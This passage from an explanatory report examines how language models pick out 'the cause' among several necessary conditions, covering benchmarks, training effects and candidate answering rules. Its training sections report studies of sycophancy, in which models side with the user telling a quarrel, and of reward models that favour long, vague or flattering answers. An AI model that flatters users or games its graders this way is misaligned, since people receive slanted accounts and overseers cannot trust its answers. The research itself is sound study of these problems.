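| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 56.1% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Stating which events were necessary and which broke a norm made little difference to these five models, and lowered Claude's score. Nearly all of the gain came from the rule. This fits the black-wire example, where the model had the relevant facts but combined them incorrectly.

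Part of the gain may come from how the answers were chosen, however. Zhang, Cong and colleagues used the same rule to check the answers to the rewritten stories, and every answer matched the rule's result. A model that filled in the facts as they did and then applied the rule would therefore have scored 100% on those stories, even if people would have answered differently. The researchers did read 310 of the rewrites and found only two faulty ones. But nobody surveyed people about the new stories, and a change of setting can change which behaviour seems normal. For example, people may judge taking a pen from a receptionist's desk differently from taking a drug from a hospital cabinet, even if the two stories have the same logical structure.

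The results on the original BIG-Bench Hard stories are better evidence, because the answers came from experiments with people. On these stories, the procedure raised six models' scores on causal questions by 3 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o gained the most, rising from 54.9% to 70.5%. But Zhang, Cong and colleagues knew these stories and the research behind them when they wrote the rule, so it could work less well on new stories.

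Their breakdown also shows that total scores on this BIG-Bench Hard task can be misleading, because 46 of its 187 questions are about whether someone acted intentionally, not about causation. GPT-4o got 85.2% of the intention questions right but only 54.9% of the causal ones, for a combined score of 62.4%. The six open models that Zhang, Tian and Zhang tested with their method scored between 53.5% and 65.8% on the task, and those totals also include the intention questions.

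### Newer studies of blame and of two independent causes

All the selection scores above come from models released by mid-2025, many of them much earlier. Today's assistants are far more capable and may choose causes quite differently. The older results show which errors to look for, but not how often current assistants make them. Two studies from 2026 include newer models, though neither tests causal selection directly.

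*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models to rate the responsibility or blame each person in a story should bear as none, low, medium or high. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are cleaning one of the buildings, but the general does not. The platoon leader chooses that building, and the strike injures the workers.

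The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human label exactly on 58% of the questions. The labels came from two psychology experts, and the benchmark kept only the 7,639 questions on which they agreed. Most models gave the exact level more accurately for responsibility than for blame, but their rankings of the people in a story were closer to the experts' on blame.

The questions presuppose that the general, the platoon leader and the soldier all contributed to the injuries, and are about how to judge each person. A model could therefore answer all of them correctly without choosing one person's act as the cause. The study's relevance to causal selection depends on the dispute about blame. If Alicke is right that people often call someone a cause because they want to blame that person, a model that assigns blame as people do has learned part of what drives their choice of causes, though it may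 have learned something separate if Hitchcock and Knobe are right.

Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of five small open models to detect whether a person in the story had acted intentionally, had a duty to prevent the harm, and so on. For intention and duty, the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time in the better models. Pushing the internal states towards "had a duty" or "acted intentionally" also made the models assign more responsibility and blame, as theories of human attribution predict. So even small models represent some prescriptive norms and use them in judging people. The study did not test whether they also use these norms in choosing causes.

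*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on questions about an effect with two possible causes, either of which could produce it alone. The models and students estimated probabilities, such as how likely one cause was, given that the effect had occurred and the other cause was present.

Suppose that a faulty toaster and an unattended pan each have a 50% chance of being present, that either one always starts a fire, and that nothing else does. If there is a fire and the pan was attended, the toaster must be faulty. If the pan was unattended, it already explains the fire, and the probability of a faulty toaster falls from 1 to 0.5. Psychologists call this drop "explaining away". Dettki and colleagues gave no base rates, so their questions have no single correct answer. The drop was only about 0.1 among the students and much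 larger in most models.

One likely reason is that people allow for causes that nobody has mentioned. To measure this, Dettki and colleagues described each participant's and model's answers with a formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)

Here *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the two stated causes, and the factor for a cause is left out if that cause is absent. Most models' answers implied stronger stated causes and a smaller *b* than the students' answers did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers implied that each stated cause almost always produces the effect and that the effect almost never occurs without one of them.

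This is weak evidence about which condition a model would name after an event that needed both. Either cause alone is enough for the effect here, and the models are asked whether a cause was present, not which of several known conditions should be called the cause. But the tendency to take a stated rule literally resembles the reasoning about the black wire. If the same habit is at work in both, models may be inclined to apply the machine's wiring rule and ignore what a reader would assume about how wires ought to be arranged. Nobody has shown that the habit is the same. Sticking to stated facts could also be useful, since inventing unmentioned causes is a form of loose attribution.

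### What a yes or no leaves out

These tests measure whether a model agrees with people, not whether it is right, so Nie and colleagues write "agreement" instead of "accuracy." For example, a model that perfectly predicted how people rate Mark when he has refused to wear a green cap would have learned a mistake that most people avoid when they compare the story with and without the cap rule.

Individual people also don't always agree with the majority. On BIG-Bench Hard's causal task, the average human score is 69.6%. Four people who answered 100 questions from HCR-Bench averaged 65.75%, about the same as the best models that saw only the question. These scores don't mean that people are bad at judging causes, because any answer that differs from the majority's is scored as wrong. If 60% of people say yes to a story and 40% say no, the correct answer is "yes" and the 40% are marked wrong.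 A model can beat the average person by predicting the majority every time, as several did with the procedure of Zhang, Cong and colleagues. For an assistant, knowing that the split was 60 to 40 may be more important than knowing which answer won.

A yes/no question about one condition also can't show which condition a model would select. The model that answered yes for the black wire might have answered yes for the red one too, or might have called the red one the main cause if it could have compared them. In most of the original experiments, people rated causes on a scale, and many of the effects are differences in degree. A model that rated the black wire 3 and the red wire 6 on a seven-point scale would closely match the human pattern, but a yes/no test could not detect this.

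A yes-or-no question also rules out the answer that would help most. Someone who finds the machine short-circuited needs to know that the red wire was touching the battery when it should not have been, and that this caused a short circuit because the black wire was touching the battery too.

Few studies look at what models write when they can answer freely. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes causal judgement, in which a model chooses the most plausible cause or effect from a set of options, from causal explanation, in which it describes how a cause leads to its effect. Causal selection doesn't fit neatly into either task. When every option was a necessary condition, all of them are true causes, so a model can't choose between them by plausibility. An explanation of how the wires produced the short circuit could also be complete and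 correct without making clear which wire was out of place.

Researchers have mostly examined explanations that models gave for a yes or no answer, and these don't always support the answer. In one of Kazemi and colleagues' stories, a group of students cheats on an exam in which only the top 20 scores get an A. John Granger refuses to cheat and gets the last A. The student just below him gets a B and narrowly misses the grades she needs for medical school. People say that Granger did not cause this. Gemini answered that he did, but its explanation ended with the point that she would probably have got a better grade if nobody had cheated. That is a reason to blame the cheats, and a user who read only the explanation might correctly blame them instead of Granger.

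The reverse can also happen. A model may correctly answer "no" about the black wire and then, when a user asks why the machine short-circuited, reply that both wires touched the battery, without mentioning that one of them shouldn't have. To find out whether a model does this, researchers would have to ask it the open question and record which conditions it names, in what order, and which norms it mentions. The scores in this section cannot replace that test, because users mostly ask assistants why something happened and seldom ask whether a single wire was the cause.

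## How could training make a model too pedantic or too loose?

A model that calls the black wire a cause of the short circuit may have learned to do so in training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

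Post-training makes models worse at predicting how people respond. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on nearly 26 million responses from psychology experiments. The base model predicted responses better in almost every comparison, most clearly in experiments on reasoning and language. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But among instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

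These figures don't show whether causal answers become more pedantic or looser. Research on training has mostly measured length, agreement and accuracy, not which necessary condition a model names. So the last step of each mechanism below, from training to causal selection, is conjecture.

### Rewards for answers a program can check

A program can check whether an outcome would have happened without a given condition (a but-for test), but it can't easily check whether people would call that condition the cause. A model rewarded on but-for tests might learn to treat "Did C cause E?" as one of them, and it would then call every necessary condition a cause.

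Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give an example of such training in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They generated random networks of ten yes/no variables, gave a model all the probabilities it needed, and asked it to calculate another one. Most of the reward depended on matching a solver's answer to within 0.01. Some questions were about what would happen if a variable were set to a given value. Others were counterfactual questions about what would have happened if a variable had been different, given what did happen.

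Suppose a machine short-circuits only when two wires both touch the battery. The black wire usually touches it, the red wire rarely does, and today both did. Training on counterfactual questions rewards a model for treating the wires alike, because the short circuit wouldn't have happened without both contacts. Training on questions about setting a variable rewards it for choosing the red wire, since making the rarer contact certain raises the chance of a short circuit more, as with the rare ball in Joe's casino game. But neither kind of training would teach the model to use that second calculation when someone asks for the cause.

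In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the training beat training on the correct answers alone for questions about setting a variable, but it did worse than that baseline at every model size for counterfactual questions, which are closest to the but-for test.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models apply written rules too literally. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict what share of people would, for example, call a post hateful. When people were closely divided, reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 family beat comparable RLHF models in only 18% of comparisons. In 85% of the cases the researchers read closely, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the written guidelines in the same way. This resembles applying the machine's wiring rule and ignoring how people talk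 about causes. However, most of the reasoning models in the study had learned by imitating R1's output, not directly from verifiable rewards.

Reasoning for longer does not seem to change moral verdicts much. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking mode on and off, and the models' verdicts changed in only 1% to 9% of them. But each model had the same training in both modes, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training. The black-wire answer isn't evidence for this mechanism either, because Zhang, Tian and Zhang applied their method to models that had not had this kind of reasoning training.

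Researchers could test this mechanism directly by training one copy of a base model on causal problems like those of Lu and colleagues and another on the same amount of arithmetic. They would then ask both copies about the black wire and about Drew's coffee order. If the mechanism is real, the first copy should answer yes more often than the second about the black wire, but less often about Drew, since the shop would have made a profit without his order. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would do so in both stories.

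A checkable reward could use the causal strength measure of Icard and colleagues instead of the but-for test, since a program can compute both. That measure ranks the red wire above the black one, but a model trained on it would also learn its mistakes, such as ranking the most predictable of the three urns first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

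### Long answers and cautious ones

Human graders may also push a model towards pedantry. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), people often find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this preference, and the assistant learns to write more. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 result in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. An answer that lists every necessary condition is longer and looks more complete than one that picks out a cause, so this kind of training might favour it.

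Reward models can have stronger preferences of this kind than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or vagueness, and compared which answers reward models and people preferred. They called an answer vague if it made many general claims instead of a few specific ones, which is close to pedantic attribution. When the exaggerated feature was vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

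But some reward models favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. One, DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, and one of them chose correctly 81% of the time in that case, compared with 56% when the correct solution was wordy.

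An answer can be long without listing every condition, for example because it explains the dead alarm in detail. To test whether a reward model favors length or completeness, researchers could have it score two equally long answers about the kitchen fire, one explaining the unattended pan and the alarm and the other listing every condition, including oxygen. The model would be rewarding completeness if it scored the list higher, but length if it did so only when the list was longer.

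Training in caution might have a similar effect. If developers reward a model for hedging and for not accusing people, it might say that many factors contributed to a quarrel, because "Eli caused the quarrel" sounds like an accusation. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the model should be more pedantic about people than about machines. Phillips and Kominsky's vending machine stories would test this, because people single out the professor who breaks a rule in one story and the lever that malfunctions in the other. If the model named the faulty lever but said that the professor and the assistant had both contributed, it would be declining to blame a person, not simply applying the but-for test, which treats both stories alike.

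### Confident answers and divided labels

Graders may also reward an answer for sounding sure. The paper *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots. It warns that voters may favour longer and more confident answers over concise or cautious ones, but does not measure this possible bias. If confidence does win votes, a model will probably learn to name one cause without qualification, which is too loose when the listener needs to know a second one.

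Training can also produce confident answers when the graders have no such preference. In the motion detector story where Suzy and Billy both follow instructions, 15 of 25 people said that Billy caused the detector to go off. Suppose developers train a model on this story, and it says yes with probability *q*. If they reward it for matching the majority, its average reward is *q*, so it does best by always saying yes. If they reward it for matching one of the 25 people chosen at random, its average reward is:

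0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This also rises with *q*. Always saying yes scores 0.60, while saying yes 60% of the time, as people do, scores only 0.52. So replacing the majority label with individual people's answers isn't enough to preserve the disagreement.

A logarithmic score does preserve it. The model states a probability *p* that a randomly chosen person will say yes. It scores ln *p* if that person says yes and ln(1 − *p*) if the person says no, so its average score is:

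0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

| Probability the model states | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | −0.984 |
| 0.99 | −1.848 |

The best score comes from stating 0.6, and false certainty is very costly.

The same arithmetic applies when people choose between conditions. If 60% of people named the unattended pan as the cause of the damage and 40% named the dead alarm, rewarding a model for matching their answers would teach it to name the pan every time and never mention the alarm.

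Base models learn to predict the next word with a logarithmic score, which rewards them for preserving such splits in human responses. Post-training can remove these splits, but that can't fully explain why post-trained models are less human-like. If they had only become more decisive, they should still pick the most common human response at least as often as base models do, but Binz and colleagues found that they pick it less often.

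### Agreement with the user's account

Suppose Dana, who threw the phone, asks an assistant who caused her quarrel with Eli and makes clear that she blames him. Naming only Eli's part would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too much with its user. The usual explanation is that graders prefer answers that agree with them, so RLHF teaches models to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how this could happen but describes the existing evidence as mostly observational.

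Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three collections of human choices between answers. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from users of a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did and how often it agreed less.

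| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. But claims about quarrels mostly belong in the lower two rows, where the result depends heavily on who chose. Training on Chatbot Arena votes would push a model more toward telling Dana that Eli was the cause than training on Community Alignment would.

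Language models that act as graders may add to the pressure. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, model graders chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated graders. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

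Giving the model information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training. An assistant with stored memories of earlier conversations with Dana may therefore side with her more often than one without them.

Some agreement is reasonable, because Dana's account may be the only evidence the assistant has. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, models more often side with the source. Researchers can test whether a model is weighing evidence or pleasing the user by telling it the same story from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes such a test, in which a model shows moral sycophancy if it clears whichever party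 is telling the story.

To test causal selection, Dana, Eli and a neutral flatmate would each report the same facts to the model. If the model named the diary to Dana and the bad mood to Eli, it would be choosing the cause based on who was speaking. Dana and Eli might also want to hear about different conditions, so each version should end with the same request, such as "Tell me what to mention when we apologise to each other".

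The choice of cause can affect what people do next. In a study from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model said they were less willing to repair the relationship.

### Summaries and requests for advice

A summary can turn a careful account into a loose one. An incident report may list a typing error, a disabled test and a shared file as contributing to an outage, while a one-line summary may give the typing error as the cause. Training could encourage this if graders like short, definite summaries, though this too is conjecture. To test it, researchers could ask models to summarize reports with known conditions, then count how many conditions the summaries keep and how often they change "contributed to" to "caused".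 Kazemi and colleagues mention earlier findings that models infer stronger causal relationships than people perceive, but those findings were not about summaries.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, June 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. Four leading models nearly always warned against inferring causes from correlations when they answered an academic question, but seldom did so when they gave practical advice. Failing to warn is a different error from poor causal selection, because Okumura's models had to recognise that the data did not establish any cause, whereas in causal selection we already know that each condition was necessary.

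The study used six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI. In one, a consulting firm's reports took 40% less time to write after the firm adopted it, but other improvements to the work might explain the change. Each scenario had two versions. The academic one asked whether the data showed that AI improves efficiency and told the model to consider causal relationships, while the practical one asked for help with a management decision. Each model answered each version ten times, which gave 480 answers.

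Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models, scored every answer from 0 to 3. Answers that scored at least 2 counted as cautious. To score that high, an answer had to mention a specific problem, such as another possible cause or reversed cause and effect. Okumura scored 50 of the answers without seeing the model's scores and agreed with it on 90%.

In a second experiment, Okumura collected new practical answers and then asked the models to reconsider in terms of causal relationships. The table shows the share of cautious answers.

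| Model | Academic | Practical | Practical, after the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Okumura concludes that the models can recognise weak causal evidence but that a tendency to be helpful suppresses their caution. Okumura suggests that RLHF may be responsible, but the experiment did not vary the models' training, so the link to RLHF is conjecture.

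The design also leaves a simpler explanation, that the model could not warn against data it had not seen. Okumura writes that both versions contained identical statistics, but in the full prompts, five of the six practical versions contained none. In one scenario, the academic version describes a department that held fewer meetings after adopting AI agents, while the practical version says only that a company wants to adopt such agents and asks where to start. Okumura explains that the statistics were shared background, but every trial was a separate session, so the model did not see them in those five practical versions.

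The exception is the consulting firm scenario, whose practical version repeats the 40% figure. It produced 34 of the 35 cautious practical answers in the first experiment. Three models were cautious in all ten of their answers to it, and Gemini was cautious in four. Okumura attributes the difference to the question, which asked how to judge the matter instead of how to carry out a plan. That may be right, but this scenario differed from the others in both its question and its repeated figure, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

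The recovery after the follow-up is easier to interpret. The models can raise causal doubts when asked to think about causation. The prompts were all in Japanese and about one subject, so the percentages may not hold for other languages or subjects.

A version for causal selection would have to include the facts in both prompts. For example, researchers could describe the website outage in full, then ask one group of models which conditions contributed to it and ask another group how to explain it to the board. If requests for advice make models looser, the second group is likely to omit the disabled test or the shared file more often, even when the board needs to know about them.

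### What could correct both errors?

Developers could keep human disagreement in the labels. Ni and colleagues trained small models to predict the share of people who would give an answer, and penalised them by the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. For the motion detector story, only a prediction of 0.6 avoids a penalty. These models beat the best of the much larger ones on most of the datasets, but they needed thousands of examples, each answered by several people. *MoCa* has only 144 causal stories, and with 25 people per story, an observed share of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

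For causal selection, recording how many people name each condition would be more useful than recording how many say yes when asked about one. Training on human responses can carry over to new tasks. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments, was 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people's responses in experiments it had not seen. But such a model would also learn people's mistakes.

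Another remedy is to use training examples that vary the stated purpose but keep the facts fixed. An engineer who wants to prevent the next outage and a manager who has to write to customers may need to hear about different conditions, so training could reward the model for answering them differently. A colleague who is angry with whoever made the typing error should get the same answer as a calm one with the same purpose, and training could reward that consistency too.

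Results from training on similar pairs of answers suggest that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training on pairs in which the longer, vaguer or more flattering answer was labelled worse. The rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' and people's rates of choosing such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

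Correcting only one error can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a reward that fell as its answers grew longer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed when they trained it without the length penalty. A developer who reduced pedantry by rewarding brevity might therefore produce a model that names one cause too confidently.

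A better reward would penalise both errors. Suppose that the kitchen's owner needs to hear about the unattended pan and the disconnected alarm. We can then count three kinds of fault in an answer:

| Answer | Needed conditions omitted | Unneeded conditions added | Unsupported causes named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, fuel, heat, an absent cook and a dead alarm | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The unattended pan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
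| Probably an electrical fault | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The unattended pan and the disconnected alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last answer avoids all three penalties. If the reward penalised only omissions, the full list would score just as well, and if it penalised only additions, so would the answers that named just the pan or an electrical fault.

Training might still raise the model's score in some other way, such as by making it sound more certain or agree with the user more. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or just moved it elsewhere, so developers have to check what the model writes after training and measure several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

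The table is also based on the assumption that the owner needs to hear about the pan and the alarm but not the oxygen. Graders would have to decide which conditions the user needs to hear about in every training example.

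## Which rule should an assistant follow when the norms disagree?

Graders can't mark which conditions a user needs to hear about unless they have a rule for deciding, and an assistant needs the same rule when it answers. Five candidates are worth comparing:

- **Majority answer:** name the condition that most people would name.
- **Full list:** give every necessary condition.
- **Best lever:** name the condition that someone can most feasibly and reliably change.
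- **Missing fact:** name the condition that the listener does not know about.
- **Necessity, then purpose:** work out which conditions made a difference, then select among them according to what the person wants the answer for.

The experiments on causal selection did not compare these rules, so the choice between them has to be made by argument. The arguments support a rule that considers necessity first and then purpose, but it needs two changes to work.

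### The best case for each rule, and its worst failure

Listeners will understand the majority answer because they expect a speaker to pick out causes the way other people do. But an assistant that follows this rule repeats people's mistakes. It would treat Mark as more of a cause of the festival fire because he refused to wear a green cap. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody has surveyed the public about most of the questions users ask.

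A fire investigator wants a full list of conditions because it cannot leave out one that later turns out to matter. For most other people, a full list makes the useful answer hard to find among useless ones. Strictly speaking, nobody can list every condition. The kitchen fire required the phone call, the carpenter who chose wooden cupboards and the birth of the cook. Anyone who writes the list has to stop somewhere, and so selects some conditions without explaining why.

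The best-lever rule suits people who want to prevent the next accident. At its worst, it leads an assistant to tell Lauren that she caused the collision by not looking over her shoulder. It can also pick out something that made no difference. If the kitchen has a cracked gas hose, replacing it is excellent advice, but it did not start the oil fire.

Naming the condition the user doesn't know about saves time, especially for experts, who already know most of the facts. But someone can know that a condition was present without knowing that it mattered, as Bob did with the thatch. The assistant also has to guess what the user knows, and it can easily slip into guessing what they would like to hear.

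The rule of necessity, then purpose resembles the two stages that courts use. Its main advantage is that it settles the facts before bringing in anybody's interests. A cook who hopes to hear only about the dead alarm and a landlord who hopes to hear only about the cook start from the same set of conditions. The other norms then help with the selection:

| What the person wants the answer for | What to select from the conditions that mattered |
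|---|---|
| Preventing a repeat | The condition that this person can most feasibly and reliably change |
| Understanding what happened | The condition whose role they don't know, given the contrast they have in mind |
| Deciding who was at fault | Departures from norms that bear on the harm, along with what each person knew |
| Explaining it to others | The condition those people would name, with the relevant norm spelled out |

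This rule fails worst when the assistant guesses wrong about the purpose of the question. A family that wants to know who was responsible for a death may instead get advice on preventing similar deaths.

The rule excludes some answers if the assistant settles the purpose before it chooses an answer. For example, if an engineer wants to prevent the next outage of a shop's website, "too many visitors" is a poor answer, because the shop wants the visitors back. A sceptic could also object that the rule is empty, and would be right if the assistant chose its answer first, since it could then pick a purpose to suit any answer.

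One of the two repairs is for disjunctive structures, such as the simultaneous pan and toaster fires. A strict necessity test would leave the assistant with no causes to choose from, so it should fall back on Halpern's definition, under which the two fires together are the cause and each is part of it.

The other repair is for cases like Banka's death, where nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. In those cases, the assistant should tell the user about the uncertainty.

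### An outage, a missed flight and a drug reaction

Three invented cases show how far the rules diverge.

A shop's website runs on main servers, which handle ordinary traffic, and backup servers, which take the overflow. The main servers send visitors to a backup only if it has a valid certificate, a digital file that proves a computer's identity and expires on a set date. The backups' certificate expired on Thursday. The monitoring software had sent a warning two weeks earlier, but to a channel that someone had muted. On Friday a sale brought a surge of visitors, the main servers couldn't send the overflow to the backups, and the site went down. It would have stayed up without the surge or with a valid certificate, and the team would have renewed the certificate if anyone had seen the warning. Priya, the engineer on call, has seen the traffic graph and the certificate error but doesn't know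 about the muted channel. While writing a list of follow-up work, she asks an assistant what caused the outage.

Maya and Tom planned to reach the gate 40 minutes before it closed. They left 20 minutes late because Tom was still packing. A crash on the motorway then held them up for another 30 minutes while Maya slept in the passenger seat, and they missed their flight.

minutes to spare = 40 − 20 − 30 = −10

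If Tom had been ready, they would have had 10 minutes to spare, and without the crash they would have had 20. Tom had wanted to allow an hour, which would also have left them 10 minutes, but Maya thought 40 minutes was plenty. She gives an assistant the record from their navigation app, which she hasn't read, and describes the rest. Then she asks, "Why did we miss our flight? Tom took forever to pack."

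**The drug reaction.** Luis has taken a heart tablet every day for ten years. A clinic gives him an antibiotic that slows the body's removal of the tablet. His kidneys also remove some of it, but they have weakened. A recent blood test showed this, but nobody told him. The heart drug builds up in his blood and he faints. The hospital's letter says that he would probably have been fine without the antibiotic, or with healthy kidneys. Luis reads only the first line, then uploads the letter to an assistant and asks why he had the reaction.

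| Rule | Outage | Missed flight | Drug reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | The expired certificate | Tom's packing | The antibiotic |
| Full list | The certificate, the muted channel, the surge, the size of the main servers, the sale and so on | The packing, the crash, the 40-minute margin, the punctual gate staff and so on | The heart tablet, the antibiotic, the weak kidneys, both doses, the infection and so on |
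| Best lever | The muted channel | The 40-minute margin | The antibiotic |
| Missing fact | The muted channel | The 30-minute queue | The weak kidneys |
| Necessity, then purpose | The certificate expired unnoticed because someone had muted the warnings | The late start and the queue together used up the margin | The antibiotic and weak kidneys probably let the heart drug build up |

The majority answers are predictions based on people's tendency to pick the abnormal condition when several conditions are jointly necessary. The other entries also involve judgement. For instance, someone could argue that automatic certificate renewal is a better place to intervene than the warning channel.

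In the outage, the best lever and the missing fact are the same, so the assistant should tell Priya about the muted channel under either rule. For Luis, the majority answer and the best lever are also the same. For the flight, the three rules that name a single condition give different answers, and each answer favours somebody: naming the packing blames Tom, naming the margin blames Maya, and naming the queue blames neither. These answers are all true, because every condition they name was necessary, but they are likely to lead the person to do different things next.

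If Priya hears only about the certificate, which she has already found, she will renew it, and another may expire unnoticed next year. If she hears only about the surge, she might spend money on larger servers. The full list includes what she needs, but she has to pick it out herself.

If the assistant names only Tom's packing, Maya can quote it in the argument and will probably plan for 40 minutes again. If it names only her margin, she will hear an accusation about the point she and Tom disagree on. Naming only the queue is most comfortable for both of them, but it gives neither a reason to change anything before the next trip.

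Luis has the most to lose. If he hears only about the antibiotic, he may refuse that drug but accept another with the same effect. If he hears only about his kidneys, he may take the same antibiotic again. Giving him the full list could be worse than either, since it would present the heart tablet as one cause among equals, and he might stop taking it out of fear. In a good answer, the assistant would explain that the antibiotic and his weakened kidneys probably let the heart drug build up. It would also tell him that he should not stop the tablet without asking his doctor, and that anyone who prescribes for him needs to know about the tablet and the blood test. This advice isn't part of the cause, but leaving it out could hurt him.

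### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI rewrote its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The passages most relevant to causal selection are about honesty and helpfulness in general, so applying them to the choice of a cause is an inference.

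An earlier version of the Spec has the clearest wording on misleading emphasis. OpenAI (2025) told its models that, by default, they should not mislead people, and said that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding was "lying by omission". By that standard, an assistant that has read the navigation record should not tell Maya only about Tom's packing. The standard applies less well to an assistant that gives a full list and puts the muted channel eleventh, because it has withheld nothing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the current version describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In Luis's case, the assistant should therefore keep the hospital's "probably".

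In the 2025 version, OpenAI also wanted plain answers, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", to questions with no moral ambiguity and no valid opposing view, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Priya's question is of this kind, but part of Maya's is not. The 2026 rewrite replaced most of the detailed guidance on style with the principle that style should follow what people prefer.

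OpenAI has also tried to reduce caveats. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". These two faults resemble pedantic and loose attribution. The notes give no measurements, so they don't show whether the update improved both or changed how the model picks out causes.

OpenAI warns against two opposite errors in inferring what a user wants. In a passage from the current Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it criticises models that follow instructions only literally, but also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may instead raise something the user has overlooked, for example that they might regret sending an angry email, and leave the decision to them. Applied to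 the flight, this would let an assistant mention the margin even though Maya asked about the packing, but not keep quiet about Tom's lateness because it has decided that she really wants peace with him.

Under the current Spec, models should also approach questions objectively by default. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model can take a side when someone asks it to, but should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America adds that the request for a particular perspective has to be explicit. Similarly, under the 2025 version's guidance on sycophancy, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. So the assistant should tell both Maya and Tom about the 20 minutes and the 30. If Maya asked for the strongest case against Tom, the assistant could write one, and she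 would know it was advocacy.

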